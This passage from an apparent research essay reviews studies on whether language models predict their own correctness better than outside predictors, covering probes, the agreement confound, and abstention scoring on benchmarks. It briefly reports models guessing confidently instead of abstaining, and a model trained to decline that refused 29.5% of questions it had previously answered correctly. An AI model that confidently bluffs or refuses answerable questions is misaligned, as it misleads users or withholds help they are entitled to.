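Qwen3-8B is the best predictor of every model in the grid, but its worst result is on itself. Gemma also does worst on itself. Mistral does best on itself, but the other models also do best on Mistral, which seems to be easy to predict. The self-predictions average 0.685 and the others 0.694, so there is no apparent advantage to self-prediction. Differences in skill and difficulty cancel out in this comparison because all models appear equally often in each group, both as predictors and as targets.

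### What an outside predictor learns from

Xiao and colleagues removed inputs to find out where an outsider that matches the target model gets its information. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama3.1-8B answered correctly, giving it the question alone, the question with the letter of the chosen option, or the question with the full response. They tested one version trained on Llama3.1-8B's record and another, which they call a generalized correctness model, trained on the records of eight models together.

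| What the predictor sees | AUROC, trained on one record | AUROC, trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

With only the question, the single-record predictor gets about two-thirds of the way from guessing to its best score, because it has learned from past results which kinds of question the target model tends to get right. Adding the answer letter lets it use its own knowledge of the subject too. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain, from seeing the full response, to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4". But their responses averaged about 200 tokens, and those to mathematical questions often contained long chains of reasoning. The predictor can also spot errors in that reasoning, so some of the gain probably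 comes from the argument rather than the phrasing.

They also removed the target model's name from the prompts of the predictor trained on eight records. They used the version that sees only the answer letter, since the style of a full response might reveal the model. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Knowing which model gave the answer helps only a little. Most of what the predictor has learned is about the question and the answer, and would apply to any model.

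This explains why the generalized model does well on models that were not in its training data. It beat the predictors trained on a single model's record for all eight of its target models, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. It then predicted Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. On Qwen3-32B, also absent from its training data, it scored 0.877, about the same as the 0.876 of the predictor trained on that model's record. It transferred less well to new sets of questions than to new models.

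Some models can also use a record of another model's past answers without training on it. When Qwen3-32B was asked to judge Gemma3-27B's answers by giving a percentage, it achieved an AUROC of 0.725. This rose to 0.796 when the prompt included five similar questions with Gemma's past answers and grades. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with such examples.

### How much the question gives away

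If questions carry this much information, a model can appear to know its own reliability merely by reading them well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, using a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than the target model, Llama-3-8B. A classifier on top of this encoder predicted from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on six data sets.

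They trace this to several cues. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject of a question helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. The form of the question also helps, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time and a guess at an open one almost never is. Faulty answer keys also make some results predictable. One data set lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer counts as an error.

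Seo and colleagues also criticize a data set called SelfAware, which tests whether models can recognize unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The expected response is the same for every model, however much it knows about mountains, so a good score shows reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

They then removed some of the cues by splitting ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, so that no subject appeared in both training and testing. The small encoder's score fell from 0.826 to 0.576, close to guessing. The score of a probe on Llama's own activations fell from 0.888 to 0.703. Much of the probe's original score had come from the subject of the question, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128.

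Seo and colleagues count this lead as the model's self-awareness. That is generous, because the encoder is an extremely weak outsider. It stores very few facts, so unlike another language model, it cannot distinguish a famous person from an obscure one. The lead is better read as an upper limit on what privileged access contributes in this test. On a data set of long explanations, separating the subjects reduced the lead from 0.153 to 0.067.

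Still, the ParaRel result is a reason for caution about the tie between Llama and Qwen. If the questions contain plenty of cues, both predictors can use them, and a small signal from the target model's own state adds little. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, the training and test questions all came from MMLU, so a predictor could learn how well the target model does in law or chemistry and then be tested on more questions in those subjects. A test on unfamiliar subjects would be harder for the outsider because its log would be less useful.

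Some evidence suggests that models do fall back on their own state in such conditions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to choose the right option. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the test topics did not appear in training. The average correlation between the percentages the models stated and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

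Yax and colleagues then compared this trained confidence with the consistency of each model's answers. For a question with $M$ options, to which the model assigns probabilities $p$, they define consistency as

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A model that favours no option scores 0, and one that always picks the same option scores 1, whether or not the option is right.

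The trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics. On medical questions, where the test topics were less like the training topics, it correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option.

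Consistency is a fact about the model, so a model might be able to detect its own consistency even when its record is no help. But consistency is a poor guide to correctness when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, which is when warnings are most needed. It is also unclear whether an outsider could judge consistency just as well. Another model might be able to guess which medical questions Qwen would answer inconsistently, just as teachers can guess which exam questions will divide a class.

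### Comparisons that favour the outsider

Some of the most striking results in favor of outside predictors come from unequal comparisons. An early example is *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023). At the time, OpenAI did not reveal the probabilities behind GPT-4's answers, so users who wanted a self-estimate had to ask GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number. The researchers kept GPT-4's answer but replaced its stated confidence with the probability that Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, gave to its own answer to the same question. Llama 2 had no record of GPT-4's past results and did not see GPT-4's answer.

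Over twelve data sets, Llama 2's confidence predicted GPT-4's correctness slightly better than GPT-4's own confidence score did, with an average AUROC of 0.66 against 0.65. For GPT-3.5, Llama 2's confidence scored 0.71 and the model's own scored 0.51. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so Llama 2's uncertainty can help predict another model's mistakes even when Llama 2 does not know the answer.

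But this comparison was between probabilities and stated confidence. GPT-4 stated the same confidence, 0.9, for half of the questions, so its stated confidence could not rank those answers. Llama 2 has the same weakness: on its own answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, against 0.74 for its probabilities. The result is therefore evidence that models state their confidence poorly, and it leaves open how well GPT-4's hidden probabilities would have predicted its correctness. A weighted average of the two estimates reached 0.70 for GPT-4, so each contained information that the other lacked.

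A later study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), made a fairer comparison by training the predictors. It found that Mistral models often estimated the correctness of LLaMA models' answers better than the LLaMA models themselves did, and concluded that such estimates are probably not specific to one model.

Xiao and colleagues also report that Llama3-70B, when simply asked whether its answers were right, had an AUROC of 0.584 and an ECE of 0.200. The generalized model, which is nearly nine times smaller, reached 0.849 and 0.025, but unlike Llama, it had trained on thousands of graded answers. After training on its own record, Llama reached an AUROC of 0.788, so training alone closed about three-quarters of the AUROC gap. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.861 on its own answers without this training, against 0.877 for the generalized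 model.

The comparison with Qwen3-8B has no bearing on whether an insider beats an outsider, although it looks fairer because both sides were trained. Qwen3-8B trained on its own record had an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers, and the generalized model had 0.867. But the generalized model is also a copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen3-8B's record and those of seven other models. Its higher score shows that adding other models' records to the training helps.

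### How far the tie can be trusted

Another weak point is that Xiao and colleagues' prompts always referred to the target model by name and in the third person, even when it was predicting itself. Llama was described as "predicting the likelihood" that a model with a certain name would respond correctly, with no indication that the name was its own. Shoemaker's hungry person never has to ask "but is it me?", but Llama would have had to work out that it was the model named, and it might have treated the question as one about some other system. A model that rereads its own response has a similar problem because, as Kadavath and colleagues note of their own experiments, it can't distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens that someone else supplied.

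This objection is not very serious for the trained predictors. Training rewards any signal that predicts the grades, so if Llama's confidence had predicted them well, 10,000 examples could have taught the network to use it, whatever the prompt called the model. The network might still have failed to learn this, because the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights and went through the examples once. The objection is much stronger against the grid of five untrained models, which had only the prompt to rely on. Repeating the grid with "you" in place of the name would take little effort.

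The timing of the prediction may also work against the target model. When given only the question, the model has to predict whether a response it hasn't written yet will be correct, sometimes after a thousand tokens of reasoning. The state that will determine whether the response is right may not exist yet. When the model predicts after responding, that state has existed, but the outsider can read the response too.

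Probes read activations directly, so they avoid the difficulty with wording. *Masked by Consensus* compared probes on the target model with probes on other models and also found no consistent advantage for the target model's own probes on full test sets. But the models succeed or fail together on many of the questions in those sets, and on these questions a good predictor of one model's correctness is also a good predictor of the other's.

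The experiments by Xiao and colleagues are also limited by the age and size of their models, the largest of which have about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study in which a 2026 frontier model and an outsider were trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. Most researchers outside the companies that build frontier models could not run such a study, because these companies do not release the weights of their strongest models, and some also withhold token probabilities.

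Moran and Whiting (2026) come closest to testing this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks (421 to 1,000 questions each), and compared the replies with the results. On factual questions, one shared scale of difficulty accounted for most of the variation in confidence. The models broadly agreed on which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how easy a question had to look before they said yes.

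Moran and Whiting then looked at questions where one model predicted that it could answer and another predicted that it could not. If models know their own abilities, the confident one should do better. It did so only slightly more often, and the difference vanished after they adjusted for some models being better overall. Claude's estimates matched Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but there the reasoning models were solving the problems before giving their predictions.

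This extends the tie to much stronger models, but only for their stated predictions. Each model gave only a yes or no per question, which conveys much less than a probability would. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted the result better than the model's own yes or no. So the yes-or-no answers left out information in the models' written reasoning, and there may be more that never appears in the text. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Llama, GPT and Claude models all overestimated their chances on tasks they had not yet tried, though most were better than random at predicting which tasks they would complete. A small text encoder can also predict a model's successes better than random.

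Experiments on whether models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do have conflicting results. A model might have a greater advantage in predicting its behaviour than its correctness, because its behaviour depends less on facts outside it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other as well as themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict it more than a different model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger.

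## Can equal accuracy hide information that only the model has?

Two predictors may be equally accurate because neither has any private information, or because the models behind them mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose Llama and Qwen answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only Llama is right on 10, and only Qwen is right on the other 10. An outside predictor that identifies exactly which questions Qwen gets right, and predicts the same results for Llama, will be right on 80 of the 100. But it has no information specific to Llama, and it is wrong on all 20 questions where the models differ.

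Now take a self-estimate from Llama that simply says "right" or "wrong", and is correct 80% of the time on every kind of question.

| Forecast of Llama's results | Accuracy, all 100 questions | AUROC, all 100 | Accuracy where the models differ | AUROC where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own results | 80% | 0.79 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama's self-estimate | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |

Anyone who tested only on all 100 questions would find a tie and might conclude that Llama has no special information about itself. This is the agreement confound, in which an outsider's information about its own success looks like information about the target model because the two models usually get the same questions right or wrong.

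Real models overlap about this much, and the overlap must grow as they improve, since two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly can differ on at most 10%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam, and all four got the same six wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of those six, but GPT-4.1 also gave the same wrong answer as two of the Claude models more often than chance would explain.

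### Testing where the models differ

In *Masked by Consensus*, Tomer Ashuach and colleagues tried to remove the confound. They treat a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$, as it reads a question, as a combination of two kinds of information:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

The public part covers features of the question that any model can pick up, such as its subject. The private part covers states specific to one model, such as whether the model recalled anything about a hall of fame in Idaho. If the private part helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, it counts as privileged knowledge.

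Nobody can separate the two parts directly, so the researchers compare two kinds of probe. A self-probe reads the target model's activations, while an external probe reads another model's activations on the same question. Both are trained on the target model's grades. The premium gap is the self-probe's AUC minus the best external probe's AUC.

The main targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a further test added the larger Qwen-3-32B. Each model also served as an outsider for the others, as did an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers instead of writing replies. Three data sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) tested factual recall, and two (MATH and GSM1K) tested mathematics. HotpotQA normally comes with supporting documents, but here the models had to answer from memory. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything,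 at every fifth layer. The main results average the AUC over those layers.

On average, two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions, then tested them separately on the disagreement subset, where one model was right and the other wrong. Training on that subset alone would have ruined the test, because Llama is right there exactly when Qwen is wrong. A probe that could predict Qwen's success could therefore predict Llama's equally well by reversing its answers.

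The table shows the premium gaps on the factual sets, with Qwen-3-32B included among the outside models. Each cell lists the gap on all questions first, then the gap on the disagreement subset.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
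| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

On all questions, only Gemma predicts itself better than outsiders do. Gemma's activations are also unusually good at predicting the other models, so it may just encode questions well. On the disagreement subset, eleven of the twelve gaps are positive and nine are statistically significant. The other three are all on Mintaka, the smallest factual set. With Qwen-3-32B excluded, the gap was significant for all three remaining models on all three sets. Small neural-network probes gave the same pattern as linear ones.

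The result was different in mathematics, where the gap on the MATH disagreement subset was between −0.011 and −0.004 for all four models. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because each pair of the smaller models differed on at least 2,500 MATH questions, more than on any factual set. On GSM1K, external probes mostly did better than self-probes, but the pairs differed on only 142 to 216 questions, too few to measure the size of their lead reliably.

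### What the gap measures

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual gap at about 5%. This appears to be the share of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score that the self-probe covers, since the differences in AUC are nearer 0.02. The paper reports both quantities, and together they reveal how well the probes did. If $g$ is the gap, $E$ the AUC of the best external probe and $c$ the share covered, then

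$$c=\frac{g}{1-E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = 1-\frac{g}{c}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, $g$ is 0.034 and $c$ is 0.068, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation gives self-probe scores of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for the three smaller models on the factual disagreement subsets. Using the best layer instead of the average raises that range to about 0.53 to 0.59. The self-probe beats the external probe on these questions but is little better than guessing.

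The low scores partly result from the test. General difficulty accounts for most of the predictive accuracy on the full sets, but it cannot show which of two models will succeed where the other fails. The probes were also trained on all questions, so their training did little to favor a faint private signal.

A more serious worry is that the disagreement subset is biased against the external probe. It contains only questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. An external probe that has learned to rely on the external model's own success will therefore do badly there, even if the self-probe uses no information that only the model has.

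I think the gap is still good evidence that private information exists. If neither model's activations contained anything specific to that model, both probes would depend on the same public features and do equally badly, so no gap would appear. If the external probe falls behind because it picks up its own model's success, then that model's activations contain information about itself that the target's activations lack. Either way, the gap implies that at least one of the two models has private information. The gap also can't come from one model encoding questions better in general, because it appears whichever of the three smaller models is the target.

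Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation. Models tend to differ on hard questions, and activations on those questions might be unusual in some way that favours self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lose more. This is a fair answer about difficulty, but it does not help to measure the private information, because the external probes would lose more anyway on questions chosen to contradict them.

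The gap on the disagreement subset has no direct value for a user. Nobody can tell which questions belong to that subset without grading both models' answers, and a user who already has the grades doesn't need to predict them. On unfiltered questions, the self-probe usually has no advantage.

A self-estimate could still be useful when combined with an outside forecast. In the invented example with 100 questions, Llama's self-estimate and Qwen's results are equally accurate as forecasts but make different mistakes. Averaging them raises the AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.89, provided that the self-estimate's mistakes are spread evenly. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they averaged GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probabilities. *Masked by Consensus* compares the probes without combining them, so it doesn't show whether combining them would help. The gain would probably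 be small, because the self-probes are close to guessing where it matters.

### What the private signal is about

The gap is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and then grows. That starting point is a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers probed. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the private signal came from memory, which differs between models even when they read the same question. According to interpretability research on simple factual prompts, the early layers assemble what the model has stored about the subject, the middle layers carry this to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer.

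Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the target model a sentence listing them, and trained probes on the result. These probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' lead over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and just over half on Mintaka. Since the model hadn't seen what the questions asked, much of the correctness signal must be familiarity with the people and things they mention.

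Familiarity is a poor guide when a model is familiar with something and has it wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and only incidentally whether the result is true. Asked to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has stored nothing about her may guess Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may say Chicago, because the two names so often appear together. He was born in Honolulu, but the model really is drawing on something it learned about him. (The paper's own example of a true completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there, so the association seems to mislead people too.)

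The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 such prompts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. To classify the mistakes, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, the model had relied heavily on the name, and they called the mistake associated. There were 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of mistake from correct answers.

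| Signal | AUROC, unassociated mistakes | AUROC, associated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe detects unassociated mistakes (blind guesses) very well, but Wikipedia page views do nearly as well without any access to the model. For associated mistakes, the probe is mediocre, and page views and the answer's probability are useless. When the model was trained to decline questions that led to unassociated mistakes, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated mistakes instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

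Some of the similarity between associated mistakes and correct answers comes from the definition. The researchers counted a mistake as associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did, so these mistakes had to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, and report that disrupting the activations at the name and at the last token, which they did not use for the sorting, also affected the two groups similarly. Their claim is also only about what internal states "mainly" reflect, so it is consistent with the 0.69. Something in the activations does distinguish mistakes such as Obama's false birthplace from true facts, but not reliably.

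Associated mistakes were only 16% of all mistakes in this study, but they were concentrated among popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated mistakes and 34% were unassociated mistakes. For obscure subjects, 1% were associated mistakes and 94% were unassociated.

This limits what a model could gain from access to its own activations. If it confidently associates a rodeo hall of fame with the wrong U.S. state, its activations will look much as they do when it recalls a fact. Access is most useful when the model has little stored about a question and the outsider has a lot. An outsider that judges by its own success will then wrongly predict that the model can answer, while the model's lack of any memory correctly predicts that it can't.

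### Questions on unfamiliar subjects

*Masked by Consensus* trained and tested each probe within one data set, so an outsider could learn which of that set's subjects the target was good at. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia and tested them on other material. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the activations at the end of the question, before any answer. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average activation for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and draws a line between them. A new question's score is its position along that line:

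$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The outside predictor was a classifier trained on the same trivia results, with an OpenAI embedding of the question as input. The researchers also asked each model for a percentage. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Outside predictor | Self-probe | Stated confidence |
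|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The outsider did better on trivia for five of the six models, but the self-probe did better on cities and birth years for all six and on medals for five. The privileged-access view predicts this advantage for the self-probe on questions unlike those in the outsider's log. The self-probe also worked well after only 160 graded questions, and about 2,560 were enough to match training on more than 48,000.

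But the outsider here was weak. An embedding of a question about Hungerford carries little information about how widely known the town is, while another language model's activations might well carry more. Ashuach and colleagues used stronger outsiders but did not change the subject between training and testing. Neither study tested an outsider that used another language model's activations on questions unlike those in its log. Doing so would be the best test of whether the self-probe's advantage on new subjects comes from private information.

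The scores also seem to track familiarity. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers about birth years were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. The model had plainly come across Milne, and its state before answering showed little sign that the date would be wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. However, the self-probe in *No Answer Needed* predicted success well on sums such as 5 plus 2 and hardly at all on word problems. A model can answer a simple sum at once, as it can a question about Hungerford, but a word problem takes several steps. The models tested on MATH and GSM1K could write up to 2,048 tokens, and their self-probes read the model's state before it wrote the first one. The contrast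 between facts and mathematics may therefore be a contrast between answers that a model retrieves at once and answers that it still has to work out. The evidence is thin, since no other language model was used as an outside predictor on the sums.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that activations before the answer encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty in mathematics and programming. The paper contrasts this notion with human judgements of difficulty. Two language models could share a notion of difficulty that people lack, so the finding need not contradict the null result for mathematics.

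### After the model has written something

All these probes read the model before it answers, when the outsider has only the question. Once the model has written its answer, the text reveals some of the information that only the model had. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) had one model read another's finished text and trained a classifier on the reader's activations to mark where a false statement begins. This classifier could match or beat one trained on the writer's own activations, even when the reader was the smaller model. The task is hard because false statements begin at well under 3% of tokens in the test data, and the classifiers trained on the writers' own activations performed poorly, with writers of only 1 to 7 billion parameters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern across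 five models. Probes that detect invented names and facts usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when moved from one model's text to another's.

Researchers can also hold difficulty constant by comparing two answers that a model gives to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations early in a response, before the text stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Simple features of the text scored 0.515, and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.641. A fine-tuned language model that read the text roughly matched the activations across questions. But the activations still gave some indication of which of two answers to the same question was right, which the question's difficulty cannot explain. The sample contained only 45 wrong answers, and the two answers also differ in wording, so this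 signal may not be information that only the model has.

### Information in the model or knowledge by the model

*Masked by Consensus* shows that the target model's activations contain some information about its own success that other models' activations do not. But the self-probe is an outsider's instrument, and the probe's success does not show that the model uses this information. A person who knew her own reliability could use such information and report it.

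In *No Answer Needed*, the models' stated confidence beat a simple probe in only three of the 36 pairings of model and test set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the probe scored 0.804 and stated confidence scored 0.502, which is no better than guessing. Two of the three exceptions were for Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence scored 0.913 against the probe's 0.835 on simple arithmetic and 0.598 against 0.499 on word problems. The third was a near-tie for Llama 3.1 8B on word problems. So a model's report can sometimes contain more information than a simple probe finds, but most of these reports contained much less.

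Some evidence suggests that models act on the signal. A few sometimes replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them to answer, and the probe gave those questions lower scores than the ones they answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe measures something like confidence. This result is partly circular, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the probe, so these replies helped set the low end of the scale.

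Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and propose to intervene by pushing activations along the probe's direction. They expect this to change how often the model is right. If the signal mostly reflects recall, though, pushing would more plausibly change how readily the model answers, as happened when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues shifted confidence in Gemma 3. If the model has stored nothing about the hall of fame, making it more confident will not enable it to recall Idaho.

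## For deciding when to abstain, does anything but accuracy count?

Suppose the target model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses $c$ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for saying "I don't know". If its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer has an expected score of

$$p-c(1-p)=(1+c)\left(p-\frac{c}{1+c}\right)$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 0.5 when $c$ is 1, 0.75 when $c$ is 3 and 0.9 when $c$ is 9. If "Idaho" has an estimated 60% chance of being correct, answering gains 0.2 points on average when $c$ is 1 but loses 0.6 when $c$ is 3.

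*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who assigned a penalty to refusing to classify something and derived the best policy for someone who knows the true probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following the policy requires knowing only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, an estimator that can't distinguish 0.80 from 0.99 makes the same decisions as one that can.

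Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of abstaining because most benchmarks set $c$ to 0. This makes the threshold 0 too, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

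They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes, which is the same rule solved for $c$. (For a target of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the question doesn't state a target, some penalties favor models that guess more and others favor models that guess less, and no imperfect model is best under all of them.

### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

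Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with $c$ equal to 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 hard factual questions, which come from fields such as law, health and software engineering and which models answer without tools. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, for a score of about −10.

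Scores rose during 2026, though more knowledge did not always come with more restraint. In April, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly (57%) but scored only 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

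Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Since it scored 46, it must have been wrong on about 22%. Carbon's company reports that, of the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 11%. Combined with Carbon's published score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. We can use these percentages to score the same answers with other penalties.

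| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, $c=0$ | Score, $c=1$ | Score, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores highest if mistakes carry no penalty, but barely better than a model that never answers if each mistake loses 3 points. The second comparison is a little unfair, because Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated the higher penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it adjusts in this way, answering only when its confidence meets whichever target is stated. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues describe say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but give no number.

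Restraint alone doesn't earn a top score either. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon fails to get right, it gives wrong answers to only 4%, the lowest rate of any model. It is not in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of all the questions correctly.

### Why the source of the estimate drops out

The benchmark counts right and wrong answers, and how a model decided to abstain makes no difference to its score. The same holds for any abstention policy that applies a cut-off to a correctness estimate. Let $S$ be the estimate and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a cut-off at $t$, the expected score per question is

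$$V=\sum_{s>t}\bigl[P(S=s,\,Y=1)-c\,P(S=s,\,Y=0)\bigr]$$

The sum depends only on how often each value of the estimate occurs with right and wrong answers (the joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$), not on what produced $S$. If the self-estimate and the outside prediction have the same joint distribution with correctness, they get the same expected score at every cut-off and every penalty, even if they disagree about particular cases such as Idaho. The score is also the same whether the model declines to answer or a separate program withholds its answer.

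This argument assumes that all wrong answers are equally harmful. A wrong date for a hall of fame is harmless, while a wrong drug dose may kill someone. Two estimators could have the same joint distribution with correctness even if one of them made most of its mistakes on drug doses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for the size of errors. We can fix this by letting $c$ vary from question to question and comparing the joint distributions of estimate, correctness and $c$. The formula still does not include the source of the estimate.

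Equal AUROCs are a much weaker condition. Take a model that is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, and two predictors that can only flag an answer as doubtful or leave it alone. The narrow predictor flags 250 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The broad one flags 550, of which 290 are wrong. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\text{share of wrong answers flagged}-\text{share of right answers flagged})$$

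which comes to 0.798 for both. The table shows the best total score a user can get with each predictor.

| Penalty $c$ | Threshold | Narrow predictor | Broad predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 550 | 430 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 350 | 410 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 350 |

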